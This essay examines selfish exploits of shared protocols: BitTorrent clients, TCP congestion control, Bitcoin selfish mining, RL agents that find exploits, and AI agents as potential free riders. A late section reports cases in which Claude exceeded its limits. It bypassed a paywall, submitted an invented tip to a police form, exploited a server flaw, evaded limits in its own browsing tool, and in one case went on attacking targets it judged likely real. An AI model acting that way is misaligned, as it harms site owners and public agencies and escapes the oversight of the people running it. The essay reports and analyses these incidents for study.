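For the live test, Piatek and colleagues joined 114 popular swarms with BitTyrant and Azureus at the same time. Azureus was the most popular client in their survey, and they ran it with its recommended settings. Both clients had an upload limit of 128 KB/s. In the median swarm, BitTyrant downloaded 1.72 times as fast as Azureus, which would shorten an hour's download to about 35 minutes. A quarter of BitTyrant's downloads were at least twice as fast.

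BitTyrant did not always download faster than Azureus. In 12 swarms the two clients finished within 10% of each other, perhaps because the seeds could not supply new pieces any faster. In BitTyrant's worst swarm, the tracker's random list gave it only three reasonably fast peers, while Azureus got eight, and the download finished before BitTyrant could find better ones.

#### What happened when everyone used it

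Piatek and colleagues then ran 350 clients on PlanetLab, all using BitTyrant. Performance improved, although they had expected it to fall because fast peers would finish early and leave. BitTyrant's fast peers connected to many others early on, so they used more of their capacity while the file was still spreading. The improvement depended on every client still giving away whatever capacity it had left after reciprocating with its partners.

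In the next test, the fast peers limited their uploads to 100 KB/s, above which their own downloads got no noticeably faster. Compared with an earlier test of single clients, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for a slow peer and from 108 to 190 seconds for a peer that could upload 100 KB/s. The slowest peers lost the most because they had relied most on other peers' spare capacity.

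Fast peers have a reason to hold back upload capacity, since many users download several files at once and can use the spare capacity in another swarm. New users would also have trouble starting, because BitTyrant uploads first to peers that send fast and gives newcomers only the capacity left over.

The client that Piatek and colleagues released chose its partners strategically, but it was not a free rider. They explain on its website, the University of Washington's *BitTyrant*, that the released version always contributes its spare upload capacity.

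### Did BitTyrant's advantage last?

*Unveiling BitTyrant* (Carra, Neglia and Michiardi, 2008) questioned both the size and the cause of BitTyrant's advantage. It simulated 350 peers downloading a 50 MB file. BitTyrant did well among older types of client, as it had in the live test. But most of its advantage came from having more neighbours, and adjusting how much it uploaded to each peer contributed little.

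The advantage largely disappeared when the other peers used a newer version of the official BitTorrent client, which unchokes (uploads to) more peers if it has more bandwidth, about √(0.6 × its upload capacity in KB/s). A peer that can upload 5,000 KB/s would serve five others under the old settings, including one optimistic unchoke, and give each 1,000 KB/s. Under the new settings it would serve more than 50 and give each about 90 KB/s, so a strategic client would gain much less from being one of them.

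The exploit also becomes less effective over time. Carra, Neglia and colleagues later calculated in *On the Robustness of BitTorrent Swarms to Greedy Peers* that after 15 minutes many of the older clients would reciprocate only with peers about as fast as themselves, or faster. In the first minutes, BitTyrant even helped other peers. A fast BitTyrant client spread its bandwidth over so many peers that it uploaded up to 25 times as many pieces as an ordinary client in the same position.

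The two teams disagree about what happens when every client uses BitTyrant. In the simulations by Carra and colleagues, the average download time rose as BitTyrant's share of the swarm grew, even though the clients were not withholding spare capacity. They attributed this to the way BitTyrant keeps lowering its upload rate to each partner. Partners stop reciprocating, and transfers repeatedly stop and restart, much as with peer B in the example.

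The difference may lie in how BitTyrant clients treat one another. Piatek and colleagues anticipated the problem and programmed their clients to recognise each other and switch to trading block for block. Carra and colleagues left this feature out because they doubted it would work. The two teams also compared BitTyrant with different ordinary clients, since Carra and colleagues used the newer official version.

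The live test is still good evidence about BitTorrent as people used it in 2006, when the official client accounted for only 2% of peers in the survey. Carra and colleagues also ran the real programs on PlanetLab and again found no gain over the newer client. So BitTyrant exploited some default settings of its time, and developers could remove much of its advantage by changing those settings without altering the protocol.

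### Did people's use of default software protect BitTorrent?

If tit-for-tat did not stop selfish clients from benefiting, people must have kept uploading for some other reason. Piatek and colleagues conclude that BitTorrent worked well "simply because most people use client software as-is". They attribute most of its performance to a small minority of fast peers that uploaded more than they had to.

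Their own survey fits this explanation. Three programs, Azureus, BitComet and µTorrent, accounted for 82% of peers, so a few developers decided how generously most peers would upload. Cohen had noticed the same effect in 2003. Many people stopped uploading once their download was complete, but the standard client kept uploading until they closed its window, which they often didn't do until they came back to the computer.

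Hales and Patarin proposed another explanation in a 2005 report, "How to Cheat BitTorrent and Why Nobody Does". As Piatek and colleagues summarise it, human and social factors cause swarms with many altruistic peers to survive at the expense of selfish ones. A selfish client might then do little harm even if someone released it, because the swarms it spoiled would die out. This could limit the harm where people can choose between several swarms for the same film, but not where a file has only one swarm.

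The release of BitTyrant tested both ideas to some extent. People no longer had to write their own selfish client, since they could install a free one that worked with existing swarms and was supposed to make downloads faster. More than 60,000 people visited its website on the first day. If programming had been the only obstacle, BitTyrant should have spread quickly.

Neither BitTyrant nor BitThief seems to have become widely used. There appears to be no published count of their users, but BitTyrant's last version dates from September 2007, and the university now keeps its website only as an archive. BitThief's programmer published the source code as it stood in January 2007, and the project page, ETH Zurich's *BitThief*, directs users to later versions without public source code. In *Towards the Coevolution of Incentives in BitTorrent* (2015), Vinkó and Hales observed that some variants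 of BitTorrent had become widely used, while others were used by a small minority or not at all. The deployed clients they name include µTorrent and Vuze, but not BitTyrant or BitThief.

This supports the view that most people stay with ordinary software even when a faster alternative is available. But they may have had good reasons to avoid BitTyrant. It was research software whose own website warned of bugs, and it may have had little advantage over the newer official client. The episode is also weak evidence about pure free riding, because BitTyrant gave away its spare capacity.

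Vinkó and Hales asked whether sharing would survive if users did compare clients and switch to the better one. They simulated 540 variants of BitTorrent in pairs, with 50 peers in each contest. When peers copied whoever was downloading faster, sharing variants beat free-riding ones in most cases. When peers looked only at whether their own speed had improved, the outcome was close to random. Vinkó and Hales suggest that real users may resemble the second group, since people rarely know how fast others are downloading.

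Their result for the first group is encouraging, but their simulation left out the conditions that favoured BitThief. It had no seeds, and every peer could connect to every other, so a free rider could not gain by finding more neighbours.

### What if an AI agent can rewrite the client?

BitTorrent users could get a selfish client without an agent to write it. Anyone could read BitThief's source code in 2007, and BitTyrant came with a Windows installer. If Carra and colleagues are right that most of BitTyrant's advantage came from extra connections, an agent that writes an elaborate client may gain little over a person who changes a few settings.

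The greater risk is that agents will change the default settings. BitTorrent clients upload by default, so an agent that leaves the settings alone will upload as much as a person who does the same. Many agents may do this because it is the least work. But an agent told to finish quickly, or to keep its principal's bandwidth costs down, might look through the settings for anything that helps, and an upload limit is one of the first things it would find.

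If only a few agents free rode, they would benefit and other users would hardly notice. In the PlanetLab experiment, free riders kept their speed advantage until about 40% of the swarm was free riding, and by then everyone's downloads took much longer. An agent can also compare clients by running two in the same swarm, as Piatek and colleagues did. Agents that did so would behave more like the simulated peers that copied the fastest downloader, among which sharing usually won. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how many seeds a swarm has, because seeds serve free riders as readily as anyone else.

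People at AI companies have already changed these settings, for a reason that the experiments did not consider. Meta used BitTorrent to download pirated books as training data for its language models. Tom's Hardware's *Meta defends using pirated material, claims it's legal if you don't seed* reports that the company told a court its employees had taken precautions against seeding. They had changed the configuration "so that the smallest amount of seeding possible could occur". PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen by direct download* (2026) reports that Meta conceded, in its August 2026 answer to another lawsuit, that some uploading had still taken place. Authors suing the chip maker NVIDIA similarly allege that it took some steps to limit seeding but did not fully prevent it, according to Van der Sar's *NVIDIA Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe,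 Authors Allege*.

The motive here was legal risk. Uploading a pirated book can count as distributing it, a separate wrong from downloading it. Van der Sar explains in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a judge had found Meta's use of books for training to be fair use, which left the claims about distribution over BitTorrent as the last unresolved part of that case. Following BitTorrent's norm of uploading can therefore expose a company to liability when the files are copyrighted, which gives it a reason to free ride even if its downloads become slower.

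That slower download is the penalty BitTorrent is supposed to impose for not uploading. *Order Denying Meta's motion to dismiss* (Lee, 2026), a ruling in a suit by owners of adult films, describes BitTorrent as a tit-for-tat system in which uploading brings faster downloads. The experiments show that the penalty can be small or absent, at least in large swarms with plenty of seeds. These cases are evidence about companies and their engineers, since nobody alleges that an AI agent chose the settings. But an agent that a company told to avoid legal risk could choose the same settings by itself.

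Agents may also carry out an attack that BitTorrent's designers had little need to worry about. Piatek and colleagues noted that a selfish user could pose as many slow peers and collect the generous treatment each one receives. They set this Sybil attack aside because clients commonly refuse a second connection from the same internet address, and most users could not coordinate many addresses. An agent that can rent machines in several data centres could do so in minutes, and a client that checks only addresses would treat each machine as a separate peer.

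## What happens when senders ignore TCP's limits on speed?

Unlike a selfish BitTorrent client, a TCP sender that refuses to slow down faces almost no retaliation from those it harms. The network rarely intervenes either. Philip, Seshan and colleagues explain in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that most internet providers forward packets (the small chunks of data that senders transmit) in the order they arrive. If one sender transmits two packets a second over a congested link and another transmits one, the first gets twice as much of the link's capacity.

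### How TCP senders share a link

When packets arrive at a router faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue and drops new arrivals once the queue is full. The receiver acknowledges the packets that reach it, so the sender can work out which ones are missing. Classic TCP treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion, so the sender halves its rate after a loss. Otherwise, it raises the rate by a fixed amount every round trip (the time a packet takes to arrive and its acknowledgement to return).

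Engineers added this mechanism after the internet's first "congestion collapse". In October 1986, throughput between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40.

Suppose senders A and B share a 100 Mbit/s link. A starts at 20 Mbit/s and B at 60. Both raise their rates at the same pace, and both lose a packet whenever their total reaches 100. The table gives their rates in Mbit/s just before each loss.

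| Loss | Both halve their rates (A, B) | Only A halves its rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30, 70 | 30, 70 |
| 2nd | 40, 60 | 22.5, 77.5 |
| 3rd | 45, 55 | 16.9, 83.1 |
| 4th | 47.5, 52.5 | 12.7, 87.3 |
| 10th | 50, 50 | 2.3, 97.7 |

When two senders both comply, equal increases in speed leave the gap between them unchanged, and each time both halve their speeds the gap halves too, so they end up at the same speed. According to Philip and colleagues, Chiu and Jain proved this in 1989 for senders that have the same round-trip time and lose packets at the same moment. Real senders rarely meet those conditions, but the outcome is usually tolerable.

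If B ignores losses, A still halves its rate after each loss, and B takes half of the capacity that A gives up. MIT's *Preparation for Recitation 14* (2009), a teaching note for a computer systems course, describes the same spiral, in which the cheat's extra traffic causes more losses and honest senders slow down further in response.

### Receivers can cheat too

Not everyone cheats as B does, perhaps because cheating requires both motive and opportunity, as Savage, Cardwell and colleagues suggested in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (1999). A web server could easily send too fast but has limited reason to, while the person downloading wants speed but seems to have no control over the sender.

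A receiver has some control over how fast a sender transmits. The sender sets its speed by the acknowledgements it gets back, and ordinary TCP gives it no way to check that they are accurate. A receiver that misreports what has arrived can therefore make a compliant server send too fast. According to a 2007 IETF draft, such a receiver can greatly increase its own download speed without the server colluding.

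The remedy is for the sender to put an unpredictable number in each packet and require the receiver to send it back. A receiver can only guess the number in a packet it hasn't received. If the sender also counts each number only once, extra acknowledgements have no effect. The sender can then enforce honest reporting instead of relying on the receiver's goodwill. An AI agent that downloads data is a receiver, so the remedy would also stop it from cheating this way. It does not stop senders that choose to go too fast, as the IETF draft notes.

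### Would selfish senders ruin the network?

If A also stopped backing off, both might send at 100 Mbit/s. The router would drop half of their packets, and each would still get about 50 Mbit/s through. The harm depends on how much capacity the lost packets waste. The senders have to resend them, and on a longer route those packets would have used capacity on earlier links before a router dropped them.

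In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each flow (the stream of packets on one connection) adjusts its congestion control to maximise its throughput. They used analysis and simulation to find the game's Nash equilibria, where no flow can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and to check whether the network still runs efficiently there.

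The outcome depends on how well senders recover from losses. TCP Reno, an older version, often stalled until a timer ran out if several packets went missing at once, so a greedy sender that caused many losses hurt itself. Akella and colleagues found that the equilibria among greedy senders were reasonably efficient when senders used Reno and routers dropped packets only once their queues were full.

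A later improvement, selective acknowledgement (SACK), lets the receiver report exactly which packets have arrived, so the sender can replace the missing ones without stalling. This made TCP better for honest users, but it also unintentionally made packet loss much less of a penalty for greedy ones. With SACK, the equilibria were very inefficient, both for routers that drop packets only when the queue is full and for those using RED, which starts dropping packets at random before the queue fills. Akella and colleagues conclude that the internet of the past could have withstood greedy users, but that the internet of 2002 could not.

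A small change to routers restored efficiency in the model. It builds on a method called CHOKe, in which the router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same flow. The router doesn't need to track what each sender has sent. A flow that fills 80% of the queue has an 80% chance of a match each time one of its packets arrives, compared with 5% for a flow that fills 5%.

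### How ordinary products take more than their share

A program can take more than its share of a link by opening several connections at once, as browsers did, even if every connection obeys TCP. If A opens one connection and B opens nine, each connection tends towards a tenth of the link, and B gets 90 Mbit/s in total. B also slows down less when a packet is lost, because only one of its nine connections halves its rate, which cuts B's total by about 6%.

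Philip and colleagues found that Mega, a file-sharing service, used parallel connections. In their 2024 experiments, Mega left some competing services with less than a fifth of their fair share of bandwidth, partly because of these connections. Mega had still not fixed the problem when they wrote.

Google's BBR, released in 2016, departed from TCP's norm in a different way. Its first version estimated how fast the path could deliver data and sent at that rate, rather than slowing down when a packet was lost. In an early Google experiment, one BBR flow took less than an equal share of a link, using 40% and leaving 60% to a single flow using CUBIC, an algorithm that does slow down after losses.

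Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019), tested the same kind of link with one BBR flow and 16 CUBIC flows. The BBR flow still took about 40% of the capacity, leaving the CUBIC flows less than 4% each. Equal sharing would have given every flow about 6%.

They traced this to the way BBR probes for spare capacity. In one of every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster than its estimated bandwidth, which causes losses. The CUBIC flows back off, so BBR measures a higher delivery rate and adopts it. BBR stops expanding only when its unacknowledged packets reach a cap of twice its estimated bandwidth multiplied by its estimated round-trip time.

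To see how this affects the other flows, let *c* be the link's capacity and *q* the number of packets in a long, full queue. Together, the CUBIC flows use a share *p* of the capacity and account for the same share of the queued packets.

1. BBR's bandwidth estimate is what the others leave, (1 − *p*)*c*.
2. About every ten seconds, BBR nearly stops sending so that it can measure the round-trip time without its own packets in the queue. The CUBIC packets are still there, so the delay it measures is about *pq*/*c*.
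3. The cap is therefore 2 × (1 − *p*)*c* × *pq*/*c*, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*.
4. BBR has (1 − *p*)*q* packets in the queue and keeps adding more until this equals the cap. That happens when 2*p* = 1, so *p* is one half.

The formula doesn't include the number of CUBIC flows, so BBR takes half of the link whether it competes with one flow or sixteen. Its regular pauses lower the average to about 40%. To test the formula, Ware and colleagues doubled the cap. The predicted share rose to 75%, and BBR's share in their testbed rose to match.

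Google's engineers had added the cap as a safeguard against late acknowledgements, not to determine how flows share a link. The norm therefore failed by accident in BBR's case. A well-resourced team optimised for speed and delay, tested BBR against one competitor, and missed what happened with sixteen. Google responded with a second version and then a third.

### Which algorithms carry traffic now, and how fair are they?

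*The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019) tested the 20,000 most popular websites. Of those it could classify, 36% used CUBIC and 22% used BBR, but BBR carried an estimated 40% or more of all traffic at the time because some very large sites used it. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all Google sites had moved to BBRv3 by 2025. CUBIC remains the default on Linux, Windows and macOS, according to the software company Fora Soft.

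Ware and colleagues also measured how much BBRv3 harms CUBIC. On their scale, zero means a flow gets at least the speed it would get under equal sharing. When one flow of the original BBR competed with five CUBIC flows on a 25 Mbit/s link, the harm was 0.68, compared with 0.09 for BBRv3. Across the links they examined, harm fell by 81% where it had been worst, but barely changed on fast links with long round trips. Short bursts of BBRv3 traffic could also make it hard for a long CUBIC download to regain its speed, much as bursts of the original BBR had.

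Other recent tests are mixed too:

- *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) found that two CUBIC flows shared a link well in all the conditions it tried. Two BBRv3 flows did so when the router's queue was short, but shared very unequally when it was long.
- *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) found that BBRv3 did not consistently dominate downloads over the satellite network, though the split between flows depended on which one started first.
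- Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, ran BBRv3 and CUBIC through a commercial home router. BBRv3 shared much more fairly when the router managed its queue actively, especially with a form of fair queueing.

BBRv3 is a clear improvement but still falls short in some conditions. Ware and colleagues note that it must coexist better with CUBIC before the IETF will standardise it.

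### Why the internet did not collapse

If Akella and colleagues are right about SACK, selfish senders should have switched off congestion control years ago. One explanation for why they haven't, given in *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems*, is that a sender sharing a link with many others has little to gain in absolute terms. Suppose 100 senders share 100 Mbit/s and one becomes twice as aggressive. Its rate rises from 1 to about 1.98 Mbit/s, a gain of less than 1% of the link. Most people will not modify their operating system for that. But the sender has nearly doubled its own speed, so the explanation holds only while changing the software takes more effort than the extra speed is worth.

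As with BitTorrent, much of the restraint comes from people leaving the defaults alone, and a few operating systems set those defaults. AI agents could weaken this protection. An agent usually needs administrator rights to change how an operating system runs TCP, but it needs none to open ten connections instead of one. It could also use QUIC, a newer protocol that typically runs inside the application, where the developer chooses the algorithm. *The Fast and the Spurious* (Mansfeld, 2026) explains that Firefox's version uses CUBIC, but an agent writing its own downloader could choose a more aggressive algorithm. People have already written such software. Lantern describes two programs for evading censorship that keep a fixed rate however many packets they lose. An agent that reads a few web pages would gain little from any of this, since short transfers end before connections settle into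 a stable share of the bandwidth. An agent that has to move a large dataset by a deadline would be more tempted.

Large companies have other reasons to hold back. Philip and colleagues point out that Google got bad press over BBR, and that companies value a truce in which each treats its competitors' traffic well so that the competitors will do the same. A company also runs many connections, which would crowd one another out if its algorithm were too aggressive.

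*Architectural innovation* (2012) extends the idea of a truce to all senders. It models congestion control as a repeated game in which senders cooperate because, if one defected, the others would punish it by abandoning restraint too. Ordinary senders cannot direct that punishment at the defector, so the idea is more plausible for a few companies that can test one another's services. The same truce could restrain an AI vendor whose agents all run in its own data centres, although it has not restrained Mega.

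Spare capacity also helps. A 4K video stream needs about 50 Mbit/s, so a family with a 300 Mbit/s connection may never notice how their programs share it.

Fair queueing works even when a sender is greedy. The router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn. If B sends at 150 Mbit/s over the 100 Mbit/s link and A also has enough data to fill the link, each gets 50 Mbit/s, and B's excess builds up in B's own queue until the router drops it. A flow that needs less than an equal share gets all it needs, and the others divide the rest, so a video call using 5 Mbit/s would leave 47.5 Mbit/s each for A and B. The underlying principle, which Shenker explains in *Making Greed Work in Networks*, is that the outcome of selfish behaviour depends crucially on how the network's switches serve their users.

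*Patterns of Congestion Collapse* (Kelly, Floyd and Shenker, 2003) shows that greedy senders can still cause heavy losses on a fair-queued link when other traffic arrives in bursts. If a router gives each connection its own queue, a sender can also get more capacity by opening more connections, just as a Sybil attacker gains by creating more identities. Providers can prevent this by dividing capacity by household or customer, because they already know which line each packet came from. They wouldn't need to know whether a person or an AI agent was sending, but most still serve packets in order of arrival.

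## Do programs that optimise one goal discover such exploits themselves?

The people who designed BitThief, BitTyrant and the download tools that open extra connections each studied a protocol and noticed a weakness. An optimiser, a program that tries many courses of action and keeps whatever scores best on a given objective, might find such weaknesses itself. There is strong evidence that optimisers can find exploits, less evidence that they do so when nobody has steered them towards one, and very little about how often this happens in ordinary use.

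### Selfish mining

The best-studied example comes from Bitcoin, which records payments in a chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, and the winner earns new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning is its share of the network's computing power. If the chain splits into two branches, miners build on the longer one, and blocks on the abandoned branch earn nothing.

The protocol expects miners to publish each block as soon as they find it. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a miner can earn more by keeping blocks secret. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) calls this counterintuitive, because miners seem to have every reason to claim a block quickly. The strategy, known as selfish mining, works by making other miners waste effort:

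1. When the selfish miner finds a block, it hides it and starts on the next.
2. If the others then find a block too, it publishes its own at once, so that two branches of equal length compete. A share *g* of the honest miners builds on the selfish miner's branch.
3. If it gets two blocks ahead instead, it continues in secret until the others are only one block behind. Then it publishes everything, and the network discards the others' blocks.

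Take a selfish miner with a third of the computing power, and suppose that *g* is 0. Each round starts with no hidden blocks and can go four ways:

| What happens | Chance | Selfish miner's blocks | Others' blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others find the first block | 18/27 | 0 | 1 |
| The selfish miner finds the first two | 3/27 | 3 on average | 0 |
| Each side finds one, then the selfish miner finds the next | 2/27 | 2 | 0 |
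| Each side finds one, then the others find the next | 4/27 | 0 | 2 |

Over 27 average rounds, the selfish miner keeps 13 blocks and the others keep 26. It therefore gets a third of the blocks, the same share it would get by mining honestly. With 40% of the mining power, it would get about 48%.

In general, selfish mining is profitable when a group's share of the mining power exceeds (1 − *g*)/(3 − 2*g*). Below this threshold, the norm of publishing blocks promptly is enforceable. The threshold is one third when *g* is 0 and one quarter when *g* is 0.5. It falls to zero when *g* is 1, so a miner of any size could gain. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which sets *g* at 0.5 and protects the network against groups with less than a quarter of the power.

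### What a learning program rediscovered

*SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could find such strategies from a reward alone. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours those that led to higher rewards. In the paper's simulation of Bitcoin, the learner could abandon its hidden branch, publish enough blocks to overtake the public chain, publish enough to tie with it, or wait. Its reward depended only on the blocks it earned.

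With *g* at 0.5, the learner followed the norm of honest mining when it had less than a quarter of the computing power, because honest mining earned the most in that range. Above a quarter it mined selfishly, and its earnings came within 1% of those from the best strategy that earlier researchers had calculated.

The learner's strategy also worked under conditions that the calculated strategy did not allow for. One test used data on how Bitcoin's total computing power varied in autumn 2019. A miner that started with 40% of the power earned 58.5% of the rewards with the learner's strategy, 56.6% with the calculated strategy and 39.8% with honest mining. The difference between the first two results was within the margin of error.

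The learner also found a new attack, which is stronger evidence than rediscovering a known one. It did this in a simplified version of Casper FFG, a voting system then planned for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Participants put down deposits and voted on which blocks to make permanent, and those who voted for a losing block forfeited part of their deposit. An earlier analysis had shown that no participant with less than a third of the votes could gain by voting dishonestly, but the learner controlled mining power as well as votes. It withheld blocks so that honest participants voted for a block that later lost, and its share of the voting rewards rose by up to 30%. Hou and colleagues knew of no earlier attack that combined selfish mining with strategic voting. Designers who check each mechanism separately can miss this kind of exploit.

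When three learners mined against one another, however, none did better than an honest miner. In one run, a learner that became more aggressive immediately lost rewards and went back to honest mining. Hou and colleagues say these results suggest, but do not prove, that selfish mining stops being profitable once three or more miners are strategic. If so, Bitcoin is better protected than BitTorrent, where free riders kept their advantage until they made up about 40% of the swarm.

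These experiments are strong evidence that an optimiser can find exploits, but people gave the learner a lot of help. They built the simulator and chose the four actions, one of which was to withhold blocks. In the tests with several learners, they also gave a temporary bonus for waiting, to expose weaknesses. An AI agent that can read a protocol's documentation and write its own code would need less of this preparation.

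### Aurora's reward left out other users

The designers of Aurora, a congestion control program, were not looking for exploits at all. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained it to choose a sending rate using this reward:

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency (delay) is in seconds, and loss is the proportion of packets that go missing. Suppose Aurora could take 50 packets a second from a competitor by sending faster, but its own loss would rise from zero to 10%. If the delay stayed the same, Aurora's reward would go up by 500 for throughput and down by 200 for missing packets. The reward has no term for the competitor's 50 packets, so the net gain would be 300.

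Aurora also had no competitors during training, because Jay and colleagues simulated a single sender. It learned to maintain its speed when a link dropped packets at random, whereas CUBIC slows down needlessly. This made Aurora faster on unreliable links, but nothing in its training taught it to share. Jay and colleagues named fairness as an open challenge. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried to add fairness constraints to stop Aurora from becoming a "bandwidth hog". *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) found that two competing Aurora flows in a simulated data centre never settled into a stable division of the link.

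Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, changed Aurora's training to see whether it would share better. One version had a penalty for lost packets four times as heavy, and another had a new penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share. A third kept the original reward but received extra information about competing flows. Each version then shared a simulated link with one CUBIC flow:

| Version of Aurora | Aurora's speed | CUBIC's speed | Ratio | CUBIC's average loss of speed compared with running alone |
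|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.03 Mbit/s | 0.32 Mbit/s | 9.5 | 24% |
| Heavier penalty for lost packets | 2.35 Mbit/s | 0.45 Mbit/s | 5.2 | 12% |
| Penalty for exceeding a fair share | 3.24 Mbit/s | 0.25 Mbit/s | 13.0 | 33% |
| Extra information | 3.17 Mbit/s | 0.28 Mbit/s | 11.4 | 28% |

The ratios overstate the damage, because CUBIC seems to have used these links poorly even without competition. Even so, changing one number in the reward halved CUBIC's loss, while the penalty meant to produce fairness made matters worse. Mbrice and Liu had tuned that penalty with a second Aurora as the competitor, and the behaviour Aurora learned from it did not carry over to competition with CUBIC.

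Raising the fair-share penalty too far also backfired when two Auroras competed. With a moderate penalty, the modified Aurora took 2.3 Mbit/s and left 1.3 for an unmodified one. With a penalty two and a half times as large, it took 3.1 and left 0.4. Mbrice and Liu suspect that the modified Aurora had learned to claim bandwidth before its competitor arrived, when the penalty did not yet apply.

The version with the heavier loss penalty had the reverse problem, getting only 1.3 Mbit/s against an unmodified Aurora, which got 2.2 Mbit/s. A developer who trains a program to hold back may therefore put its users at a disadvantage, which gives other developers a reason not to do the same.

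This was a student project with a simplified simulator, and Mbrice and Liu trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the tests show how a program can end up taking too much without anyone intending it. Whether the program treats other traffic fairly depends on the reward and the training conditions, and a designer who measures only the program's own speed will not notice if it is unfair.

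### When language models write or run the protocol

Language models can now produce protocol code in bulk. In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025), four models each wrote 3,000 variants of BBR, the Google algorithm whose first version crowded out CUBIC. The researchers excluded variants that didn't compile and ran the rest in 408 emulated network conditions, including broadband, Starlink, 4G and 5G. They compared each variant's utility, a measure of performance, with that of ordinary BBR and a version with better settings.

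That comparison does not show how a variant would treat a CUBIC flow on the same link. A utility score that counts only the sender's own results favours any variant that gains speed by taking bandwidth from other flows. Google's engineers missed the unfairness of BBR, a single design that they had tested themselves. A search through 12,000 candidates would be more likely to find an aggressive one, and such a score would rank it highly.

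*CCA Reimagined* (2026) did look at fairness, in a different set-up where the language model decided how much data the sender could have in transit. Flows run by the model shared fairly with one another, but conventional algorithms outcompeted them by increasing their sending more aggressively. So a language model doesn't automatically take more than its share, but this is only weak evidence of restraint. The model may have been outcompeted because it reacted slowly, since it acted only when another component called on it, and one way of timing those calls proved too conservative.

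### Claude's workarounds on real websites

SquirRL and Aurora learned from a reward for a single task. Companies also train language-model agents to follow instructions and avoid harm, so these agents might stop at a restriction that a simple optimiser would ignore. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes some cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

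The cases fall into four groups. Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, obtained data that a site had restricted or charged for, and got around limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

Two of the cases involved norms much like those that internet protocols rely on. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, reports that Claude obtained vote totals that are public but normally sold for a fee, which is a simple example of free riding. No person had authorised this, and Claude did not access or change any voter registration records. In the other case, Claude submitted an invented tip through a form that a police department uses to collect them. Such a form is useful only while most people who fill it in are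 honest.

Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed earlier in the year. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case it described.

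These cases are better evidence of unprompted exploitation than SquirRL is. Claude found a way past an obstacle to its task, though nobody had given it a list of actions that included avoiding the fee or rewarded it for trying. The cases also differ from Aurora's, because the owner of a site that restricts its data or charges for it has stated what they want, whereas Aurora had no information about its competitors' wishes.

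Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) has some evidence that thinking it was in a test does not fully explain why Claude behaved this way. In the more serious incidents, Claude was attacking what its instructions described as simulated targets, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later edited one transcript to give stronger signs that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking, although it recognised a higher risk of real harm.

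### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for serious incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins, but it doesn't measure how often Claude breaks milder norms, because Anthropic was looking for severe cases and most of the transcripts showed no sign that Claude could have reached a real website.

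Anthropic also considers the serious behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This argument is weaker for the October cases, because an agent can run into a fee during an everyday task like looking up information, without any instruction to attack.

As Rijo points out, the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic is still reviewing a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts and its own internal use of Claude, and plans to report further instances of unintended behaviour.

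Estimating a rate would require knowing how often Claude stopped at a restriction as well as how often it carried on. Interpreting that rate would also require a figure for people doing the same tasks, since some of them avoid fees too. Even a low rate could matter to website owners. If agents met a million restrictions a day and worked around one in every 10,000, there would be 100 breaches a day.

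## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Researchers have measured how often crawlers disobey robots.txt, whereas Anthropic's report on Claude's workarounds didn't say how often those happen. In the largest controlled test so far, crawlers from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI fetched no pages from a site once its robots.txt file banned them, while ByteDance's carried on much as before. These results are evidence of how companies behave and don't show what a language model would choose.

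### From a 1994 proposal to an internet standard

An MIT undergraduate wrote the first known web crawler in 1993 to measure the web's growth (Kim, Bock and colleagues, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). The following year, Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt so that site owners could allow friendly crawlers and exclude badly behaved ones. It remained an informal convention until the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022.

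Suppose that a newspaper puts this file on its website:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

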